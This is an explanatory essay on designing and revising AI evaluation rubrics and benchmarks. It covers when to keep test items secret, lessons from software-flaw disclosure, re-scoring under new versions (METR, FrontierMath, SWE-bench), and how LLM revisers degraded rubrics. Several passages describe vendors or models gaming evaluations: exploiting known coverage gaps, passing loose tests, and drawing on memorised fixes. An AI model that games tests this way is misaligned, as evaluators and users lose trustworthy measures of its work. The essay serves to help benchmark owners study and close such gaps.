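Keeping exam questions secret can make candidates prepare for everything, but it can also make them prepare for nothing. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, explains this by comparing exam questions to police on a road. Drivers obey the limit everywhere if there are many police in unknown places, but they risk speeding everywhere if there are very few. When there are few, announcing where the police are would at least slow traffic on those stretches.

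Suppose the shop's policy has 40 rules and its test covers ten of them. Preparing the assistant costs a vendor the same amount for each rule, and each wrong answer on the test costs the vendor $1,000 in lost sales. If the shop announces which ten rules it will test, the vendor prepares the assistant only for those, so it answers every test question correctly but may be wrong about the other 30 rules.

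If the shop keeps the ten rules secret, each rule has a 25% chance of appearing on the test. Leaving one out then costs the vendor $250 on average, so the result depends on the cost of preparation:

| Cost of preparing one rule | Rules prepared if the shop announces the ten | Rules prepared if it keeps them secret |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 | 40 |
| $400 | 10 | 0 |
| $1,200 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose there are $m$ questions on $n$ rules, with a penalty $K$ for each wrong answer and a cost $V$ for each rule. Secrecy is better when $V < \frac{m}{n}K$, and announcing is better when $\frac{m}{n}K < V < K$.

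An intermediate choice can do better than either. In the earlier version of the article, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), Lazear also considers announcing a larger set of questions from which the examiner will draw. If the shop names 20 rules and tests ten of them, each has a 50% chance of appearing. Skipping a rule then costs the vendor $500 on average, while preparing for it costs $400, so the vendor will prepare for all 20. The shop could name up to 24 rules and the vendor would still prepare for all of them. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, similarly find that intermittent periods of heavy surveillance can be part of the best strategy for policing.

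In Lazear's basic model, learning one item doesn't make another easier to learn, but for software it often does. Suppose the vendor could connect its assistant to the whole policy for $5,000 or write scripts at $400 a rule. If the shop announces ten rules, the vendor writes ten scripts for $4,000. If the shop keeps them secret, the vendor would lose $10,000 in sales by not preparing at all, so it pays for the connection and the assistant learns all 40 rules. An owner should therefore find out how candidates prepare before deciding what to announce.

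The same reasoning applies to the known-issues list. From an entry about a coverage gap, candidates can learn which work the audit doesn't check. This does the most harm when they would otherwise have done that work because they thought someone might check.

### Drawing the test at random

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of mistaken belief in AI testing. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and an AI developer may know others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no incentive to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that there is always some possible world in which this leads the developer to build the wrong AI model.

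If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a private set, the developer has to guess what the set contains and may work on a task the evaluator has never thought of. In the shop's case, a vendor might check its return terms because it doesn't know that the rubric ignores them.

How well this works depends on what the developer believes. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is at most $4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}$, where $B$ is the largest difference a choice of model can make to the score on any one task. $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the tasks' real importance, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The loss can never exceed $B$, so the bound tells us nothing new once the distance reaches 0.25. An evaluator also usually can't measure what a developer believes.

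Secrecy also wears out. If the evaluator reveals $k$ tasks in each of $t$ rounds, from a world of $N$ possible tasks, the limit on the loss grows in proportion to

$$\frac{kt}{kt + N}$$

assuming that the developer starts with an accurate view of what matters. With 400 possible tasks, ten rounds of ten tasks bring this fraction to 0.2, while ten rounds of 40 bring it to 0.5. But short tests are noisy. An assistant that would answer 80% of a large pool correctly has a standard error of about 13 percentage points on ten questions and 6 on 40.

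New questions don't solve the problem if they come from the same unbalanced source. If the shop writes new questions about delivery every month but never asks about returns, vendors will notice the pattern. The evaluator has to find the missing areas and add them. In the model, if each round shifts 10% of the test towards these gaps, the part of the limit due to the original imbalance falls to about 35% of its starting value after ten rounds. A smaller error remains because the corrections are imperfect.

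Truong and colleagues checked these patterns in a 400-task simulation based on the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The simulated evaluator's tasks covered only four of eight underlying skills. Without corrections, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With corrections, the loss rose and then fell. No real developer took part, so the simulation illustrates the theory but doesn't test how companies behave.

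Truong and colleagues suggest user complaints as one source of corrections. A known-issues list can therefore weaken a private test by revealing its gaps, but it can also strengthen the test by getting them filled. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the owner fills the gaps. Truong and colleagues find the worst results when an evaluator publishes many tasks and rarely updates them, which they say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

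### Evidence from software security

People who find security flaws in software have faced a similar choice for decades. They can publish a flaw immediately, or tell only the vendor and wait for a repair (a patch). Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) argue in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* that the better policy depends on how the number of attacks changes after disclosure and after a patch.

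Disclosure seems to speed up repair. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC, a US centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors, and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster and were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled.

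Nobody assigned flaws to public or private disclosure at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 in the researchers' data stayed unpatched, and argued that the curves contradict the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. The plot shows that the result depends on how one analyses the data, but it doesn't refute the estimate of 29 days, because it doesn't adjust for differences such as severity.

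Disclosure also helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, and the risk of a first attack was higher. A course summary from Temple University, apparently of the same study, adds that the total volume of attacks didn't change, and that attackers used the flaws more intensively but for a shorter time.

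A quick patch from one vendor doesn't protect everyone. Lin, Hassan and Adams studied flaws that affected several organisations' products and found that the organisations released fixes a median of four days after disclosure. But the median gap between the first and last patch for the same flaw ranged from 35 days to more than a year, depending on the group of flaws. Similarly, correcting a rubric doesn't help evaluators who keep using an old copy, as IQuestLab apparently did with SWE-bench.

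Some of this evidence should carry over to rubrics. Publicity probably puts pressure on a rubric's owner too, and candidates can probably exploit a gap sooner if they read about it. The numbers are much less likely to carry over, because software patches in the early 2000s have little in common with audit criteria.

A rubric's owner can also correct past scores if it has kept the candidates' answers, but a software vendor can't undo a break-in. Early publication is therefore safer for rubrics, though a corrected score doesn't compensate a customer who returned a coat on day 45 because he trusted System A's answer that he could. Owners know who their candidates are, so they can disqualify one that exploits a listed fault, whereas people who attack software are often anonymous.

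A coverage gap can be easier to exploit than a software flaw. An attacker who reads a short security notice may still need considerable skill to build a working attack, but a vendor that reads "no criterion checks the return window" only has to stop checking it.

### Comparing the choices

An owner can combine several of the options below, and use different ones for different faults.

| Choice | Main advantage | Main cost | Best suited to |
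|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Readers can discount the affected scores at once, and the owner is under pressure to act | Candidates can use the gap until the owner closes it | Faults that candidates already know about, or that an interim ruling has closed |
| Fixed delay | The owner has time to make a repair first | Readers may rely on bad scores in the meantime | Faults that are easy to exploit and take days or weeks to repair |
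| Class of fault only | Other owners learn what to look for in their own rubrics | Outsiders can't reproduce or dispute the finding | A fault in one part of a large private test |
| Held-out items, meaning criteria or questions that candidates don't see before scoring | Candidates can't prepare for the exact items | Errors in the items are harder to find, and each use may reveal something | High-stakes scores with an independent reviewer |
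| Random selection | The pool of questions can be public, so outsiders can check it | Scores are noisier, and a small test may not motivate candidates | A large pool that covers the whole construct |

A delay in publishing an issue should end on a fixed date even if the repair isn't ready. Otherwise the owner can postpone publication by postponing the repair, and loses the deadline pressure that seems to make software vendors act faster. During the delay, the owner can mark the affected scores "under review" without giving the reason, which warns readers without pointing candidates to the gap.

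Publishing only the type of fault does little to hide the specific gap when the rubric is short and public. If the shop announced that its criteria "do not cover some factual statements," a vendor could read all ten criteria and find the gap in minutes. The same announcement about a private test with thousands of questions would reveal much less.

Random selection is fairest when the owner draws one set of questions per round and uses it for every candidate. Separate draws would give some candidates easier questions than others. The owner should also draw after candidates have submitted their systems, because if an earlier draw leaked, candidates could prepare for those questions. Rubric Dropout similarly uses random selection, but during training.

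The shop can publish its entry on the missing returns criterion immediately. Its interim ruling already fails any assistant that gives a wrong return window, so a vendor can't gain much from reading about the gap. The ruling should take effect by the time the entry appears. Without a ruling, the shop could reasonably delay the entry for a week or two while it wrote the new criterion.

### Contesting a score based on secret items

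Secrecy is also unfair to candidates in some ways. A vendor that loses a point on a secret question may not know what the shop asked or whether the expected answer was wrong.

Hidden questions are likely to contain errors. At the rate of major faults that Auto Benchmark Audit reported for existing benchmarks, about ten of 40 hidden questions would be faulty, and no outsider could report them. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can be harder to audit and less accountable to the public.

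Kleinberg and Raghavan also object that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works, and that information leaks out as people observe the evaluator's decisions. A vendor that has entered five rounds, or has hired someone who wrote the questions, can learn a lot about a secret test that a new vendor can't. Secrecy may then reward experience with the shop more than the quality of the assistant.

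One remedy is to show a candidate, after scoring, the questions it failed, with its answers and the judge's reasons, and then retire those questions. This uses up questions quickly. If the shop has 60 hidden questions, uses 20 per round and reveals them all afterwards, it needs new ones after three rounds. It could reveal only the questions under appeal, but it would still have to retire those, because the vendor now knows them and might tell others.

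The shop could instead let an independent reviewer see the hidden questions and decide appeals. The reviewer could be the same retailer the shop might ask to reopen disputed issues. Before scoring, the shop can publish a cryptographic hash of the questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. The reviewer can then confirm that the shop didn't change the questions after seeing the answers. The reviewer still has to read the questions to judge whether they are fair, because the hash can't prove that.

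Each question the shop hides should test a published criterion. A question about a customer's order history can reasonably surprise a vendor, but the vendor should already know that it must protect customers' data. Required criteria in particular should always be public, because most vendors will pay for expensive work only if they know the shop requires it.

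## Releasing a revised version and re-scoring

Every interim ruling adds to what a judge has to read alongside the rubric. Eventually the owner has to work the rulings into the text and decide what to do about scores already published. The owner can patch the current version, issue a new one, or retire the rubric.

### Patch, new version or retirement

A patch is enough when a change, such as a corrected spelling or a repaired link, leaves every candidate's result the same. The owner can confirm this by re-scoring saved answers. If any published score changes, the rubric needs a new major version number, because people will otherwise compare scores from different rules. In its known-issues entry, the shop promised the fix for System A in version 1.1. Since the fix takes away System A's pass, the shop should call the revision version 2 and update the entry.

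On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its scoring formula, lowering recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. The update log of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records the correction and its date, but METR still calls the measurements version 1.1. Anyone who finds a 1.1 figure in an old article has to work out whether it predates the correction. Calling the corrected measurements 1.1.1 would have avoided this.

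Retiring a rubric makes sense when no repair would make its scores meaningful again, for example because the answers have leaked or too many items are faulty. An owner can also retire part of a scale. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A retired rubric should stay online with the reason it was retired, since people will keep quoting its scores.

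### Version 2 of the shop's rubric

Version 2 adds an eleventh criterion, "The reply gives the return window in the written policy." System A fails it, and Systems B and C meet it. The pass mark stays at 80%. The table compares two ways of scoring version 2. The first only adds the new criterion to the sum, and the second also makes it and the privacy criterion required.

| System | Version 1 | New criterion added to the sum | New criterion and privacy required |
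|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100%, pass | 10 of 11 (91%), pass | 91%, fail (return window) |
| B | 90%, pass | 10 of 11 (91%), pass | 91%, fail (privacy) |
| C | 80%, pass | 9 of 11 (82%), pass | 82%, pass |

Adding the criterion to the sum costs System A nine points and changes nobody's result. With the two required criteria, only System C passes.

The scores of B and C rise slightly although their answers are unchanged, so a reader who compares C's 82% with last month's 80% might think the assistant had improved. Stating the version beside each score, as the known-issues entry already requires, should prevent this. The shop should also rank only the candidates that pass, because a table sorted by total would still put A and B above C.

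The change log could look like this. Issue 3 is the separate entry for the scoring rule that let System B pass.

| Change | Reason | Issue closed | Effect on published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add a required criterion on the return window | A candidate could score 100 and give customers false terms | 1 | System A fails |
| 2. Give judges the written returns policy | Judges can't apply the new criterion without it | 2 | None by itself |
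| 3. Make the privacy criterion required | A candidate could reveal a customer's data and still pass | 3 | System B fails |

The release should also include the date from which version 2 applies, a statement that version 2 replaces the interim ruling of 5 March, and a link to version 1. It should report the results of new attacks on version 2, because the count from version 1 no longer applies.

### Scoring old candidates under both versions

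Scoring the same saved answers under both versions of the rubric shows how much of a change in score comes from the revision. This takes little work when the answers contain what the new criterion covers. Otherwise the owner has to test the candidate again, and the old candidate may no longer exist.

METR released version 1.1 of its task collection in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 73 tasks added, 15 removed and 53 changed, which took the total from 170 to 228. METR generally removed or changed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had errors or a model could easily game it. It then re-scored only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software that runs them, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

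| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. But estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the time horizon for models released since 2023 now doubled every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which means that version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. METR accepted this to get a better set of tasks. Version 1.1 was also more precise for models with the longest time horizons. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

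METR had also replaced its testing software, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. With the new software, the estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164, but METR concluded that the software explained a fairly small share of the overall changes. Cursor's rerun of two coding benchmarks did not include such a comparison.

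For the oldest models, METR joined the 1.0 estimates to the 1.1 trend and marked those points on the chart. This seems a fair compromise, as long as everyone who copies the chart keeps the marks.

The assistants being scored can also change between rubric versions. Suppose System A's vendor corrects the return window. The assistant's score rises from 91 to 100 under version 2 of the rubric but stays at 100 under version 1. Because the version 1 score doesn't reflect the repair, the shop should record which version of the assistant it scored.

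### Faults that reject right answers

Fixing false rejects tends to raise scores, while closing loopholes tends to lower them, as it did for CVE-Bench. The largest recent revisions mainly fixed false rejects.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It said it believed most of the flags were valid and would publish corrected scores after a thorough human review. The notice gave readers a reason to discount the existing scores a month before the corrections were ready.

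Epoch AI released the revised version on 12 June. The change log in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350, and links to the old version. Scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The rise suggests that most of the errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong. A wrong reference answer in mathematics would do this, because a model is unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by chance. But removing problems can also raise a percentage. Tier 4, the hardest group, lost 7 of its 50 problems, so a model that had solved 20 of the 50, and none of the 7 removed, would rise from 40% to 47% with no change to any mark. Owners can separate the two effects by also publishing scores on the items that appear in both versions.

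OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified led it to abandon the benchmark in February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the audit covered 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve them. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that reject correct fixes. In one problem, the test file imports a function by a specific name, so a fix without that function fails before any test runs. In another, the original programmers had repaired three faults at once. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three, so models often made the requested repair and still failed.

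False rejects like these can reward cheating, because a model trained on the original fix can reproduce the function name the tests expect, while other models have to guess it. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Rewording the tests could not undo that, so retiring the benchmark was reasonable.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that pass rates on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that a similar audit found about 30% of the tasks broken. If that share holds for the public tasks, about 70% of them were sound, so the best model must have passed at least roughly a third of the broken ones. Loose tests, lucky guesses and prior knowledge of the fix could all explain those passes.

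An audit that starts from a model's failures is good at finding false rejects, but it will miss most loopholes, because a model that exploits a loophole passes. A benchmark owner looking for both kinds of fault should sample passes as well as failures. The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the 362 problems OpenAI did not examine. OpenAI also has an interest in finding false rejects, since these benchmarks score its own products and false rejects lower its results.

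Another approach is to correct false rejects during scoring. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents fix bugs in conversation with a simulated user. If an agent's fix works but fails a test written around the original programmers' solution, the judge can propose a modified test, and a pass on that test counts as an "equivalent pass." A second model from a different family reviews each verdict and can rewrite it before it takes effect. This can give credit to correct fixes that nobody foresaw, but two agents may then face different tests, and an agent's own work influences how the judge tests it. The shop could use a milder form, logging every exception it grants and writing the recurring ones into the next version.

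### A fault in the scoring formula

METR's March correction changed no tasks and needed no new runs. The mistake was in how METR turned passes and failures into a time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the model, which can be written as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that an AI model completes a task, $t$ is the time a person would need, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure included a penalty on large values of $\beta$, which made every curve slightly too shallow.

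A shallow curve overstates the time horizon of a strong model. Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. Its time horizon $h$ is then $2 \times 4^{1/\beta}$ hours, which is 8 hours if the slope $\beta$ is 1 and 11.3 hours if it is 0.8. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it has little evidence at the long end to correct the curve. For weak models, the error tended to make the horizons too short.

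The same analysis found that the formula can lower a model's score when its performance improves, and the correction did not fix this. METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, a strict improvement on its real performance. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the model's occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve and raising the estimate. Any owner with a complicated scoring rule can test for this problem before a release by improving some saved answers and checking that no score goes down.

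### Whether revision converges

A revised benchmark can still have many faults. SWE-bench Verified was itself a revision, made in 2024 when OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. The 2026 audits still found many faults in both Verified and its recommended replacement, so neither expert review nor a fresh set of tasks was enough to avoid them. The audits covered different kinds of samples, so their fault rates can't show whether newer versions have fewer faults.

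Repeated revision can make a rubric worse. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had language models revise rubrics for four rounds, with a general instruction to look for ambiguity, gaps and criteria that another judge might misread. The rubrics were used to grade 108 reports on security weaknesses in 12 invented cloud systems, and a report had to meet every criterion to pass. The researchers had planted the main weaknesses, so they knew which reports were right.

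The table shows what happened to a rubric written by hand. The revisers were three models from Anthropic's Claude family.

| Reviser and restriction | Correct reports passed at the start | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, none (two runs) | 97.2% | 5.6% and 11.1% |
| Haiku, none | 97.2% | 5.6% |
| Sonnet, none | 97.2% | 63.9% |
| Opus, same number of criteria | 97.2% | 72.2% |
| Opus, deleting or merging only | 97.2% | 100% |

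Most of the added criteria required advice on how to fix the weaknesses, which was never part of the task. The revisers seem to have moved the rubric towards their own idea of a good report.

A second rubric went wrong in the opposite direction. Its one earlier revision, based on correct verdicts on 36 reports, had added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. Opus deleted that question for nearly every system, calling it "vague" in one change note. The rubric had caught every report with an omission its author hadn't anticipated, but after four rounds it caught 25% of them in one run and 8% in the other.

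Testing the rubric on examples written by the same model did not reveal such problems. In one trial, a model wrote test reports, each with an intended verdict, and the judge matched at least 71 of 72 of those verdicts in every round. Yet the rubric was failing 94% of the genuinely correct reports.

Asgari and colleagues also revised a rubric for answers that people had checked against source documents. The share of faithful answers the rubric passed fell from 71.4% to 46.4% after one round and was 48.2% after two. The share changed little in the second round but remained far below where it started, so a rubric that has stopped changing isn't necessarily a good one.

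Outside evidence worked better. When the reviser saw the 36 reports with their correct verdicts, a single pass or fail for each, the share of correct reports passed rose from 5.6% to more than 80%. All the judges and revisers were Claude models and the main task was artificial, so other models might drift less, or differently. The shop's version 2 has better support than these self-reviewed rubrics because it is based on a customer's complaint and a written policy.

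Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues that nobody should expect to reach an ungameable rubric. Some critics would keep AI systems that review scientific papers out of use until they can resist gaming. Hullman replies that this goal assumes a stable set of detectable criteria that never conflict and that identify good science in any context, which decades of research on scientific practice have not produced. Standards also conflict and shift over time. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than the Earth-centred one but at first less accurate, so a reviewer who put accuracy first would have rejected it. Whichever criteria a journal chooses, authors will put more effort into meeting them and less into things that are harder to detect, such as better theory.

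Hullman's argument is strongest for broad constructs such as good science or helpfulness. She accepts that machines can check for plagiarism, fake citations and missing materials. The shop's return-window criterion is closer to these, and revision could settle its wording. Revision may not settle whether eleven criteria together describe a good assistant, since the answer may change with what customers want. But her argument is no reason to stop revising, because a rubric can become harder to game even if it can still be gamed.

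Hullman asks developers to state what each signal is supposed to indicate, what assumptions it relies on, how it should affect the decision, and how people may adapt to it. The shop can do this in a change log for each new criterion. It could write that a wrong return window costs customers money, that the criterion assumes the written policy is up to date, and that vendors may script the 30-day window and neglect exceptions such as sale goods. The shop can then check those exceptions for the next fault.

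### Limiting the damage a revision can do

Revisions tend to make rubrics longer. If every criterion is required and each wrongly fails 5% of deserving candidates, independently of the others, a rubric with ten criteria passes only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of deserving candidates. The shop's rubric has two required criteria, so it would pass about 90% at the same error rate. Asgari and colleagues saw this effect with general criteria for faithfulness to sources. Going from three criteria to ten cut the share of faithful answers that passed from 77.5% to 41.2%, while the share of unfaithful answers caught rose only from 92.5% to 95.0%.

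The owner therefore needs a way to tell which required criteria are worth keeping. Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each failed answer equally among the criteria it fails, so each of $k$ failed criteria gets a share of $1/k$. The share counts as credit if the answer is actually bad and as blame if it is good. For an all-or-nothing rubric, this equal split matches the Shapley value, a standard method for dividing credit among contributors.

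Suppose the shop later adds a third required criterion, that the reply names the returns policy, and re-scores three saved answers:

| Saved answer | Required criteria it fails | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Privacy | 1 credit |
| Bad | Return window, naming the policy | ½ credit each |
| Good | Naming the policy | 1 blame |

If the owner deleted the third criterion, the good answer would pass and both bad answers would still fail. Deleting the privacy criterion would let a bad answer pass, because no other criterion catches it. Each criterion's share of the credit depends on which other criteria are present, so the owner has to recalculate the shares after every deletion. A criterion with no credit may still guard against a fault that doesn't appear in the saved answers.

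This last weakness is serious for rare faults. Asgari and colleagues therefore combined the calculation with a rule that stopped automated revisers from deleting or rewriting criteria that came from people or labelled examples. The combination kept nine of ten revision sequences within five percentage points of their starting quality. On a set of conversation summaries, however, it recovered only about half of what the revisions had lost.

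The saved answers need to include enough good ones, as in the tests of repairs before publication. One rubric in the study caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. It would still have 89% accuracy on a test set in which nine-tenths of the reports were flawed. Reporting the two rates separately shows how often a rubric rejects correct reports.

Revisions can also make a criterion too narrow. In the experiment, Sonnet turned the open question about other weaknesses into a closed list of expected ones, and the rubric stopped catching most omissions that weren't on the list. The shop would make a similar mistake if it shortened its new criterion to "The reply says 30 days." That would be easier to judge, but it would reward a wrong answer as soon as the shop changed its policy.

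Finally, an owner usually knows the candidates' results before it changes the rules, and the choice of rule can change those results substantially. In METR's analysis, other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% time horizon by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the figure for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to a little over 7, mostly because the model did very well on a few of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR published the alternatives next to its own choice, so readers can see how much that choice matters. An owner who kept the alternatives private could pick whichever rule suited a favoured candidate and defend it as sound statistics.

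The best protection is to set the new rules and the pass mark in writing before re-scoring any assistant. This protection is imperfect here, because the shop already knows how all three assistants answer and that a pass mark of 85 would leave it with none. It can keep the mark at 80 for version 2 and try the rubric on a fourth assistant that nobody has scored. If it later wants a different mark, it should announce the change before seeing the next candidates' replies.
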